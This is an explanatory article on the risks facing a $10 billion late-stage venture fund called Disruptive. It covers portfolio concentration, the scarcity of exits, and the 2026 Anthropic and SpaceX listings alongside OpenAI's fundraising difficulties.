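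The experience of Tiger Global, a New York investment firm, shows the risk of investing a very large fund quickly. It closed a $12.7 billion fund in March 2022, after investing much of the money in startups when prices were near their peak. Valuations then fell sharply, and the fund showed large paper losses. Disruptive plans to make fewer investments, so it can be more selective, but its two-year schedule exposes it to the same risk.

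### The risk of holding ten companies

Ten companies spread the risk well if their results are unrelated. In *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2005), John Cochrane used data on more than 7,000 US startups from 1987 to 2000 and estimated that a single startup's yearly returns had a standard deviation of about 89%. The standard deviation measures how far returns typically are from their average.

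Late-stage companies should be somewhat steadier, so suppose the figure for each is 60%. The table shows the approximate figure for a fund that owns equal amounts of several such companies. In the last column, the companies tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.3 (0 means no relationship and 1 means they move in step).

| Number of companies | If their results are unrelated | If their correlation is 0.3 |
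|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 19% | 36% |
| 30 | 11% | 34% |
| 100 | 6% | 33% |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 companies to 100 hardly reduces the risk. Disruptive's companies will mostly be in AI and defence, so a fall in AI valuations would hurt many of them at once. Adding twenty more AI companies would not reduce this risk much, but adding a few in unrelated industries would. A limited partner can also protect itself by keeping its commitment to Disruptive a small part of its total investments.

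Owning only ten companies also means the fund may miss the few big winners. Suppose one in 20 late-stage companies returns ten times the money, and Disruptive is no better than chance at finding them. It would have a 40% chance of owning at least one with ten companies, and a 79% chance with 30. Davis clearly believes he can do better than chance. Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, told Bloomberg that high concentration is a high-risk strategy that best suits large growth investors such as Thrive.

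### The argument for buying late

Thrive first invested in OpenAI at a valuation of $29 billion and in SpaceX at $38 billion. OpenAI is now seeking money at $1.25 trillion, 43 times as much, and SpaceX listed at 47 times its earlier valuation. Thrive's gain per share was smaller than these multiples because both companies issued many new shares, including when SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Still, when Thrive first invested, both were already larger than the $20 billion company in the example above.

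Thirty years ago, most of this growth would have happened after companies listed on the stock market, and ordinary investors could have shared in it. Now companies can raise very large amounts while private, so a fund that invests at a late stage can still benefit from that growth.

AI companies also need far more money than earlier startups did. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and has committed to spending nearly $900 billion, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Several well-known venture firms had to raise new funds to join its rounds.

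Founders' freedom to choose their investors helps Disruptive less than Davis suggests. A founder with many offers can pick the one with the highest valuation, which reduces the investor's return, and the founders most eager for Disruptive's money may be those few other investors want to back. Davis's long friendships with founders might get him a fair price in a good company, and the fund depends heavily on this.

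### Too many startups for too few buyers

About 250 startups reached a valuation of $1 billion between January and late August 2026, compared with 193 in all of 2025, according to Crunchbase figures in Newcomer. They will all eventually need to be sold or go public. Newcomer wrote around the end of October that high interest rates have made acquisitions harder to finance and that stock market investors want only the best companies.

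Disruptive's companies will be larger than most of these startups, which makes them easier to list but harder to sell. Only a few technology companies could pay $70 billion for a startup, and regulators would probably examine such a purchase closely. Licensing a startup's technology and hiring its staff, as Nvidia did with Groq, is quicker, but the Justice Department's inquiry may discourage similar deals.

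US venture firms raised about $45 billion in total in 2015, and Andreessen Horowitz raised a third as much by itself in January. Peter Walker of Carta also pointed out in *A16z Raised 15 Billion as VC Concentrates at the Top* (2026) that for funds of this size to pay off, private companies have to sell or list for more over the next decade than ever before.

Limited partners who have received little cash back may also be unable to keep committing to new funds. This could affect Disruptive even though it already has its commitments. If Disruptive invests in a company at a $20 billion valuation and the company needs more money two years later, another investor has to pay a higher price in the next round. That investor will often be another very large fund with some of the same limited partners.

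The shortage of exits seems the more serious problem for Disruptive. The best private companies may well keep growing, as SpaceX did, but the fund needs several companies to do so within a few years, and then needs investors willing to buy their shares.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 showed that the market can absorb an enormous new company. The AI developer sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It first raised $81.3 billion, and CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* later put the total at $93.5 billion. The increase is almost exactly 15% of the first amount, so the banks probably used their usual option to sell 15% more shares. Anthropic arranged to sell another $26 billion in shares privately at the same price.

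The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to $73.85 within a week, then recovered to $112 on 1 December. The next table compares them with SpaceX's, using prices from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026).

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Highest price by 30 November | $225.64 | $115.10 |
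| Close on 30 November | $137.92 | $106.45 |
| Change from the offer price | +2% | +28% |

Venture firms that bought Anthropic shares early have large gains on paper, but most of them cannot sell yet. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock market report, existing shareholders can sell up to 303 million shares from 15 December and about a billion more in three steps by 2 February. At $112 a share, these would together be worth about $147 billion, more than Anthropic raised in the listing. Founders and large shareholders have to wait up to a year.

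The price could fall if many of them sell. But the sales would also give limited partners the cash they have been waiting for, and some could invest it in new venture funds.

In June, investors wondered whether the stock market could absorb about $300 billion in new shares from SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, within a year, according to Newcomer's *AI Pushes Markets into Uncharted Territory*. SpaceX sought $75 billion and Alphabet almost $85 billion. Anthropic's $93.5 billion and its $26 billion private sale bring the total to about $280 billion before OpenAI has listed. The market has coped so far, but investors may be less willing to buy shares in the much smaller companies that Disruptive will want to list.

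### OpenAI and the falls in AI shares

OpenAI is having more trouble raising money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and is still struggling to find enough investors, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which cites the Financial Times. SoftBank and the venture firm Sequoia are expected to take part, but OpenAI may have to accept an even lower valuation. It has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027.

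Shares in AI companies fell sharply at the end of October, just after Disruptive closed its fund, and stayed volatile in November. Investors worried that spending on AI was not paying off quickly enough. Jensen Huang's sudden resignation from Nvidia made things worse, although he soon returned. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, was down 4.6% at one point on 25 November, but the S&P 500 ended that week with its largest gain since April 2025.

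A longer fall would hurt the companies that Disruptive's older vehicles own, but it would help the new fund, which probably has most of its money left to invest. The investment firm Glade Brook, which has just raised $1.1 billion and usually aims to triple its money in about five years, is planning for such a fall. Its founder, Paul Hudson, expects high interest rates and the cost of AI infrastructure to cause a "shake-out and a crunch" in parts of the market, and wants to invest more aggressively in 2027, according to The Irish Times.

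If Disruptive could invest in its $20 billion company at a $14 billion valuation instead, it would need an exit of $49.4 billion rather than $70.6 billion to triple its money. To benefit from a shake-out in 2027, it would have to hold back enough of the $10 billion until then, which may mean investing less often than once every ten weeks.
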